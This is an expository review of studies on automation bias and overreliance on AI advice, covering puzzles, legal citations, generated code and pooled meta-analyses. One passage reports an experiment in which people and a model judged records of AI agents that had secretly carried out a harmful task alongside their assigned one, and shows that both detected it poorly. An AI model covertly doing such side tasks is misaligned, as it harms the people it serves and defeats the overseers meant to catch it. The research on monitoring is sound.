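A language model will answer almost any question in fluent prose, usually with reasons. Whether people catch its wrong answers depends partly on how hard the answers are to check, and researchers have studied tasks that differ widely in this:

| Task | How a person could check the answer |
|---|---|
| Short puzzles | Put the answer back into the puzzle, which takes seconds |
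| Small visual details in films | Find the scene, since little text online describes it |
| Mixed questions of fact, reading and reasoning | Search the internet or reread the passage |
| A business case | Compare the recommendation with the interview notes and figures |
| Citations | Look up the source, then read it |
| Computer code | Read it and run it, though a security flaw may not show when it runs |

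People missed many errors even when a check would have taken seconds.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people were given puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

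In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) on the screen. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and always with a short explanation.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
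| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct final answers, all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so the 79.8% is not an overreliance rate. Relative to the control group, these answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, or 31% of the correct answers people gave without the chatbot. But people consulted it on only about half of these puzzles. If the whole loss came from those puzzles, accuracy on them fell by 27 points. People would then have given up about 59% of the correct answers they could have reached alone, or more if they mostly consulted the chatbot on puzzles they found hard.

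The chatbot still helped on balance. If it was wrong half the time, people with it averaged about 51% correct, five percentage points more than people without it. By the same calculation as for software that marks cancers, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their accuracy, provided they used it the same way. This threshold is low because people did badly on their own.

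Average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it. That 11.7-point rise is about twice the rise in accuracy, so people became more overconfident. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. It hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it), but it did affect whether people who rejected a wrong answer then solved the puzzle. Under the limit, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time.

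In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
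| Correct, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Share of correct answers lost when the chatbot was wrong | 28% | 29% |

With payment and feedback, people rejected wrong answers twice as often, but this probably overstates how much their overreliance fell, because the incentives also made them much better at solving the puzzles without the chatbot. They had more correct answers to lose, and by the calculation in the last row, wrong advice made them lose about the same share as before. This estimate is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. It suggests that the incentives worked mostly by making people think harder about everything, which is still useful.

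The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Few workplaces could provide such feedback, since someone would have to know the right answer to every case.

Some people were more easily misled than others. Across the three experiments, accuracy depended more on whether the chatbot was right among people who trusted AI more. This effect, measured as an odds ratio, was multiplied by 2.8 for each standard deviation of additional trust. It was smaller among people who enjoyed effortful thinking more (multiplied by 0.83 per standard deviation) and among those with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (multiplied by 0.69). However, participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so a good experience with the chatbot may have raised it.

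### Giving up "I don't know"

In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. The AI gave advice on film details that was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people without AI said "I don't know", or something equivalent, to 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask an AI.

Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and only 9.2% with it. The AI's advice must therefore have led people to answer some questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right, as well as to guess where they would have left a blank. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

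Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. "I don't know" cost nothing. One of them reminded people of these terms at every question:

| | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

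Payment helped, but people with AI still lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it. Anyone who left every question blank would have lost nothing.

The result was much the same when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does in many search engines. "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% without payment, and from 39% to 7% with it.

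Many organisations rely on staff to refer doubtful cases to a specialist. If a chatbot has the same effect on them, referrals will drop after its introduction even if nobody has become better at the work. It is unclear whether it would, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice that is usually right. They also did not record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere, so the people who rejected it may have looked up the answer or trusted their memory.

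### Professional work and harder questions

The best-known experiment with professionals is now dated. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, which required combining figures with notes from interviews. Consultants without the model reached the right answer about 84% of the time, and the rate was 19 percentage points lower among consultants with it.

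Like the students in Skitka's flight task, the consultants had the evidence in front of them. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its errors on the business case are a poor guide to what current models get wrong. A more lasting problem is that the consultants could not easily tell which tasks suited the model, since the case looked like ordinary consulting work.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked whether people can correct a model on the questions it is least sure about. The questions came from tests of reading, reasoning, science, factual research and the detection of deception. One group saw the two most likely answers from the model, GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. A second group used delegation, in which the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, asked the person for help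 with the others and put together a final answer. A third group had neither kind of help.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of help | 43.5% correct | 19.3% correct |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

When the model was right, accuracy was 25 points higher when people were shown its answers than with delegation. Showing the answers raised accuracy by about 17 points compared with no help. Accuracy with delegation was about eight points lower than with no help, but that difference could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, none of the differences was statistically significant.

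Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overreliance because the suggestions helped only when the model was right. That alone is weak evidence, since correct advice should help even a perfectly sensible user more than wrong advice does. Their figures on behaviour are stronger evidence. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. But 22% of the people who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong still answered correctly, presumably because the model's second suggestion was sometimes right.

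Unlike in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people given wrong advice were no less accurate than people given none. This is limited reassurance, because people without advice answered only 19% of these questions correctly and so had few correct answers to lose. All the groups could also search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so some people without advice may have got the same wrong answer from another model.

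The researchers examined 191 questions one by one. On 15 of them, most people without help were right, but most people who saw two wrong suggestions were wrong. Eight of the 15 were research questions that people could have looked up. Only a few people answered each question, so some of these reversals would have happened by chance. The suggestions seemed to help most when they made checking easier, for instance by telling people what to look for in a long text. They did the most harm on tedious questions, where people used them as a shortcut.

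The experiment also shows that a human check may add little when the model is much more accurate than the person checking it. On the full set of questions, the model was right 69% of the time, and the majority answer from three or more people was right 50% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing the more confident side's answer raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the model's answers to the science questions.

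People did especially badly when they read records of AI agents at work and judged whether anything was suspicious. In about two-thirds of these records, the agent had secretly carried out a harmful task alongside the one it was given. People's majority judgement was right for 42% of the records and the model's judgement for 58%, so answering "suspicious" every time would probably have been more accurate than either. People noticed familiar kinds of fraud, while the model was better at spotting routine steps that departed from the instructions, such as a payment of the wrong amount.

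### Invented citations

Citations provide some evidence from real work, because language models sometimes invent sources and anyone can later find out whether a source exists.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that do not exist. That is 0.13% of all the references examined, but only some of those date from 2025, so the rate for that year was higher. Invented references were more common in fields that had taken up AI quickly and among small teams of early-career researchers. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

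A title search would have exposed most of these invented references in under a minute, so their publication is good evidence that many authors do not check each reference. Published papers cannot show what share of invented references authors catch, because the ones they catch never appear in print.

Lawyers have an even stronger reason to check, because a judge may punish them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions from around the world that involve such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. New cases fell from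 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

He may be right, but the count isn't enough to tell, because nobody knows how many drafts contained an invented citation. Even if courts had noticed every filing with one, people would have caught 77% of them before filing if there had been 10,000 such drafts, and 99.8% if there had been a million. The database also leaves out incidents that never lead to a written decision. In one such incident, judges had questioned an attorney about invented material in his brief but had not yet issued an opinion, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) left it out of its analysis of American lawyers in the database.

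Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use has grown similarly across legal work, the number of new cases has fallen by more per use of AI than in total. Better models or more careful checking could explain this, and an organisation deciding whether its own lawyers check enough would need to know which.

Most cases in the database involve people who represent themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, finds that 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents involved such people and 18% involved lawyers. These counts do not show that lawyers check better than other people. Lee warns that his figures do not establish how often each group makes errors. Estimating that would require knowing how many filings each group writes with AI.

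Individual cases show that professionals don't always check AI output, even when their duties require it. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, so lawyers can pick up AI-generated citations without asking a chatbot for them. In October 2025, two American federal judges also acknowledged that their staff had used AI in drafting orders that the judges later withdrew because of errors.

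Looking up a case shows only that it exists. For one British immigration case, Charlotin lists one invented decision and four real ones that the lawyer misrepresented. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute in Delaware in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Catching an error like that requires reading the decision, which takes far longer than looking it up.

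Lawyers who use specialised research software still need to read the sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieved real documents before answering. Those rates measure the tools' errors, not how lawyers used the tools, and newer versions may do better.

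In a randomised experiment, the total number of tasks is known, so error rates can be calculated. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students six legal tasks to complete with a legal research tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with no AI. Both systems made the students considerably faster on most of the tasks. Work done with the research tool contained about as many invented sources or facts as work done without AI, whereas work done with o1-preview contained more. The choice of aid therefore affected how many errors remained, but the finished work alone does not show whether the research tool made fewer errors or the students caught more of them.

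### Errors in generated code

Programmers can run generated code, which exposes many mistakes immediately. Security flaws are harder to catch because a program can work as intended and still let an attacker in.

Two experiments from 2023 reached different conclusions about how AI assistants affect the security of code. Perry and colleagues, in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities. Sandoval and colleagues, in *Lost at C*, had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C. Students with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10%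 higher than students without one.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Perry and colleagues chose tasks in which security was the main difficulty, while the students in the other experiment wrote an ordinary program in a language where people easily create security bugs even without AI help. Both experiments were small and used models far weaker than today's, so neither gives a useful estimate of the current risk.

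In a more direct test, OpenAI researchers planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and paid human contractors to review it (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Models trained to criticise code caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. People working with such a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, so human review was still useful for rejecting the model's mistaken complaints.

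*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) studied 16 developers working on projects they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they were not approving its code automatically, but the code they kept may still have contained errors. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

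Relying on AI may also make it harder to learn how to spot its mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. On a quiz about the library immediately afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to find errors in AI-written code that uses the library.

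## How large the effect is across pooled studies

In experiments with pilots, clinicians and users of language models, wrong output reduced the number of correct answers by anywhere from zero to about two-thirds. A meta-analysis pools several studies into one estimate, which should depend less on any single experiment. The best-known estimate for automation bias is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

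### Where the 26% comes from

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers and found 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields that met their criteria. But the 26% comes from only four of the 74. Goddard's doctoral thesis gives the full calculation:

| Study | Wrong without the aid | Wrong with erroneous output | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
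|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 40 of 57 (70%) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
| Tsai, 2003 | 78 of 180 (43%) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Sowan, 2006 | 29 of 72 (40%) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
| Southern, 2009 | 25 of 98 (26%) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
| Pooled | 172 of 407 (42%) | 231 of 427 (54%) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

The risk ratio is the risk of a wrong decision with the erroneous output divided by the risk without it. Three of the four studies tested doctors reading electrocardiograms with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, Sowan had nurses look for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions, so it did not compare advice with no advice. The 26% figure therefore applies mostly to electrocardiograms and the software of the 1990s and 2000s.

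The size of the effect also depends on which decisions one counts. Southern's study had 105 doctors in training but contributes 210 decisions to the total, apparently because each doctor counts twice. The most serious decision was whether to recommend an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Seventeen of the 56 doctors who saw the wrong computer reading recommended it, compared with 5 of the other 49. The risk ratio for that decision is 3.0, but the study contributes a ratio of only 1.57 to the pooled figure.

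The four results differ no more than one would expect by chance, but a real difference would be hard to detect with so few studies. Goddard also had too few studies to test for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones.

### From a risk ratio to an expected number of errors

The 26% increase in risk is relative, so if people working alone would get 30% of cases wrong, it raises their error rate to about 38% (0.30 × 1.26). The confidence interval gives a range of 33% to 43%. The baseline error rate must be measured on cases that the aid gets wrong. People may find those cases harder than average, so their error rate across all cases could be too low a baseline.

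The pooled ratio is unreliable when the starting error rate is very high or very low. If people were wrong 80% of the time to begin with, applying the ratio would make them wrong 101% of the time, which is impossible. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students withheld a safe medicine in 7.4% of cases without alerts. Applying the ratio gives 9.3% for cases with a false alert, but the actual figure was 64.3%.

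The share of correct decisions that people lose is a better number to apply to other settings. In Goddard's pooled totals, people were right 57.7% of the time without the aid and 45.9% when its output was wrong, so they lost about 20% of their correct decisions. This share can't exceed 100%, and it equals the overreliance rate if wrong output never leads anyone to a right answer. Among the medical students, the risk ratio was 1.6 for missing alerts and 8.7 for false alerts, but the shares of correct decisions lost were similar, at 56% and 61%.

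Suppose a program screens 10,000 invoices a year and gets 200 wrong, and that clerks working alone would miss 60 of those 200:

| Assumption | Errors missed | Caused by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio of 1.26 | 76 | 16 |
| Clerks lose 20% of correct decisions | 88 | 28 |
| Clerks lose two-thirds, like the pilots with the wrong-engine checklist | 153 | 93 |

The range is too wide for a company to judge whether its clerks are an adequate check, but it can help the company decide how large an effect a test of its own clerks should be able to detect. The calculation also leaves out whatever the clerks gain when the program is right, and most of the studies Goddard reviewed found that people did better overall with an aid.

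Goddard's thesis also describes four studies in which clinicians answered before and after consulting a computer. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of all cases. In one of these studies, by Westbrook, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, but clinicians abandoned a right answer in 7% of cases, about a quarter of those they had first answered correctly. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of those clinicians would have changed their minds without consulting the computer.

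### Harder checks and more automation

In their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single tasks as well as during multitasking, with which human factors researchers had mostly associated it. The single tasks were typically diagnosis, where the aid's output was hard to verify. They concluded that mental load matters more than the number of tasks. Few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition, so the review is better evidence about where automation bias occurs than about its size.

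However, the effect can be large even when the aid's advice is easy to check. The medical students could have looked up each medicine in an on-screen drug reference, and Shaw and Nave's participants could have checked a puzzle answer in seconds.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the degree of automation (DOA), or how much of the work the automation does. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed and were less aware of the state of the system. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers pooled rankings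 of the conditions, which give the direction of the effect but not the number of extra errors to expect.

Most of those experiments used students and simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the same trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. More automation did not make crews worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation improved.

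Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the automation that guided crews through procedures kept working. Crews could not follow the aid into a mistake because it made none, so this objection seems decisive with respect to overreliance. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that crews reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased. It is still unclear whether the trade-off holds for experts in realistic work.

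### People with AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis of people working with AI. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together, but not overreliance itself. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

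| Comparison | *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| People with AI v people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| People with AI v the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But on average, people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

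Overreliance alone can't produce that shortfall where the AI performs better than the person, because someone who accepts every answer does exactly as well as the AI. People using the AI do worse than it only if they reject its correct answers more often than they correct its wrong ones. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%, so people using the AI would have gained four percentage points by always accepting its answer.

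Where people were better than the AI, they improved on average with its help, so overreliance did not pull them below their unaided level. In one experiment, people alone classified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI alone with 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Results varied widely between experiments, and more than 90% of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. On decision tasks, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, they did better (*g* = 0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

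### How often people accept right and wrong advice

Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of ten datasets comes closer to measuring overreliance, because it records what people did when the AI contradicted them. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

In about 210 of every 1,000 decisions, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. In about 130, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right. People missed the chance to correct themselves in about 139 of the first group and gave up their right answer in about 26 of the second. In these experiments, underreliance led to more than five times as many wrong decisions as overreliance did.

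The 80% covers only people who were right at first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* counts every case of wrong advice, and people failed to override it in 56% to 65% of those cases, depending on how the interface presented the advice. They also overrode correct advice, so excessive trust does not fully explain their errors. Overrides of correct advice made up 20.8% of all trials and overrides of wrong advice made up 9.7%, so people would have been more accurate if they had accepted all the advice.

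Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the person and the AI decided separately and a second person broke ties without seeing the AI's answer. Accuracy was about 4.5 points higher than with ordinary AI advice. But the tiebreakers sided against the AI in only 47% of the disagreements in which it was wrong, because people tend to find the same cases hard. The procedure accepted more of the AI's errors than ordinary advice did, so it would be a poor choice where those errors are much more harmful than others.

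### Why the estimates differ

The most recent broad review gives no pooled figure. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) covered 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Some studies counted agreement with wrong recommendations, some counted complete changes of answer and some used the weight of advice, so an average across them would have no clear meaning.

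The choice of comparison can more than double the measured effect. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, when the system failed to flag a dangerous prescription, the share that students caught was 28.7 percentage points lower than when they had no alert system, and 69.5 points lower than when the alerts were correct. Romeo and Conti, like Sánchez, use correct suggestions as the baseline when they describe radiologists' accuracy in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment as dropping with wrong suggestions.

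Experimenters also decide how often the aid errs and which errors it makes, and both may differ from what happens in ordinary work. In Bond and colleagues' study of 30 physicians, which Romeo and Conti review, half of the single computer diagnoses were wrong. Sánchez warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice, partly because the experimenters set the error rate.

It also matters what evidence people have to check the aid against. A pilot can compare a fire warning with the engine instruments, but someone who has forgotten a detail of a film may have no way to check a chatbot's answer. If that person abandons a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one, an employer learns little about how well people use contrary evidence when they have it.

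Published small studies tend to exaggerate the effect if journals favour significant results. If the true error rate rose from 30% to 38%, a study with 50 independent decisions per group would reach statistical significance only if the observed difference were about 19 points, more than twice the real one. The study would need about 575 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the real difference.

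Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, and argue that any such bias would have favoured successful combinations of people and AI. Researchers studying automation bias may have the opposite incentive, because a study in which a computer misleads doctors is more striking than one in which they ignore it. Romeo and Conti may have added to the problem by searching for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which researchers are less likely to use if they weren't looking for such errors. Even so, three of the 35 studies found no automation bias, including one in which decision-makers mainly followed advice that matched their ethnic stereotypes.

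### Effects by setting

The table below compares results when the aid was wrong or failed to flag something. The pooled heart-trace studies, the puzzles and the film questions all have a risk ratio of about 1.25, but the share of correct answers lost ranges from 20% to 67%. An organisation could start with the row closest to its own work, paying particular attention to what its staff can check the aid against.

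| Setting and source | Comparison | Not correct, before → after | Risk ratio | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly heart traces, four studies (Goddard) | No aid or handwritten orders v erroneous output | 42% → 54% | 1.26 | 20% |
| Wrong-engine advice to pilots (Mosier and colleagues) | Traditional v automated checklist | 25% → 75% | 3.0 | 67% |
| Gauge events the aid missed (Skitka) | No aid v silent aid | 3% → 41% | 13.6 | 39% |
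| Dangerous prescriptions (Lyell and colleagues) | No alerts v missing alert | 49% → 78% | 1.6 | 56% |
| Safe prescriptions (Lyell and colleagues) | No alerts v false alert | 7% → 64% | 8.7 | 61% |
| Cancers the tool missed (Taib and colleagues) | Same readers without, then with, the tool | 29% → 61% | 2.1 | 45% |
| Puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | No chatbot v access to a wrong one | 54% → 69% | 1.26 | 31% |
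| Film details, no payment (Marcoccia and colleagues) | No AI v AI that was nearly always wrong | 73% → 91% | 1.25 | 67% |
| Business case (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | No AI v GPT-4 | 16% → 35% | 2.2 | 23% |
| Questions a model got wrong (Xu and colleagues) | No help v two suggested answers | 81% → 75% | 0.9 | None |
| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | First v final answer, where the person was first right | 0% → 20% | – | 20% |

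## Why people miss the errors of an aid

Someone who approves a wrong output may never have looked at the evidence against it, may have looked without taking it in, or may have understood it and followed the aid anyway. These failures need different remedies.

### What people looked at before following a wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) separated these possibilities by logging every reading that people opened. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid diagnosed it and the student ordered a repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Students also had two side tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. The researchers trained them to diagnose the faults themselves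 and warned them to check the aid.

In the first experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. In the second experiment, 88 students each responded to a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student had responded, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown.

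| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened them all | 11 | 5 |
| – could not correctly report what they showed | Not asked | 4 |
| – knew that they contradicted the aid | Not asked | 1 |

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the aid had opened every reading they needed.

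In the first experiment, students who caught the aid's error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing".

In the second experiment, five students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Four of them could not report the readings correctly, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when the real flow was much lower. They may have invented the memory after accepting the diagnosis, but only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling what they had checked, which suggests that the four had not paid attention to the readings. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Five people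 are too few to show how common inattention is compared with noticing a contradiction and discounting it.

Competition for attention is one likely reason the 13 students left their checks incomplete. People have to respond to a side task at a set time, while skipping a reading causes no trouble as long as the aid is right. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored automation poorly while doing several tasks, which supports this explanation. But people also skip checks when they have time for them.

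### When people see both sources

If people discounted contrary evidence because they preferred computers, they should also discount it when they can see both sources. Besides the written engine problem, Skitka gave 69 students one about a car and 61 students one about a nuclear reactor. In each problem, a computer and the gauges disagreed, and the students knew how reliable both were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to 1 (always follow the computer), the average scores were 0.01 for the engine, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor.

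An average near zero could hide opposite preferences that cancel out. The most common scores in the engine problem were −0.33 and 0.33, and Skitka inferred that some students systematically favoured the computer and others the gauges. But the two sources were equally reliable in 6 of the 18 choices, so a student who always followed the more reliable source, and always chose the same one when they tied, would score 0.33 or −0.33 (6 ÷ 18). These scores are therefore not evidence that anyone discounted the better source.

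In the car and reactor problems, one source indicated that the car should be stopped or the reactor shut down, while the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Participants tended to choose action. In the reactor problem, students followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it indicated a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges indicated one. This preference was stronger when overheating could release radioactivity, and it disappeared when the car would have to stop in a dangerous neighbourhood, so some of it was ordinary caution.

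This makes the results from simulators harder to interpret. The aids in those studies often indicated that action was needed when the other instruments indicated that it wasn't, so some errors of commission may reflect a readiness to act on any warning. Testers can check for this by including false reassurances as well as false alarms.

### When checking or disagreeing takes extra work

People can also accept an aid's answer instead of searching for themselves because accepting an answer is easier than working one out. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to check a diagnosis. They completed 91.1% of the necessary steps for the most complex faults, which also required them to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid carried out repairs by itself were the most likely to skip those adjustments.

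People may accept more of an aid's errors when they have to correct the ones they find. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people who reviewed greenhouse gas emissions values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a value as wrong corrected fewer values and accepted more wrong ones than participants without that extra step. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

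Some participants may have noticed an error and let it pass to avoid the extra work. Others may have stopped looking carefully because finding an error only meant more work. In both cases, the first remedy is to make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it. Many approval screens require one click to approve but a written reason to reject. If a company needs the reason, someone other than the reviewer could write it.

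Beck and colleagues drew their prediction from earlier research on people who check someone else's coding of survey answers. People therefore save effort in this way when they check human work as well as when they work with AI.

### Shared responsibility and rare errors

People may check less because they feel the aid shares the job. Groups of people have a similar problem. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

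The evidence is weaker for aids. Among 39 students in Skitka's flight task, those who felt more strongly that the aid took over responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66). But the students reported this feeling after the task, so those who had relied on the aid may just have been describing what they had done. Adding a second student did not increase errors, although having another person to notice them could have offset any loss of effort.

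Rare errors are hard to spot even for someone who feels fully responsible. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting anything.

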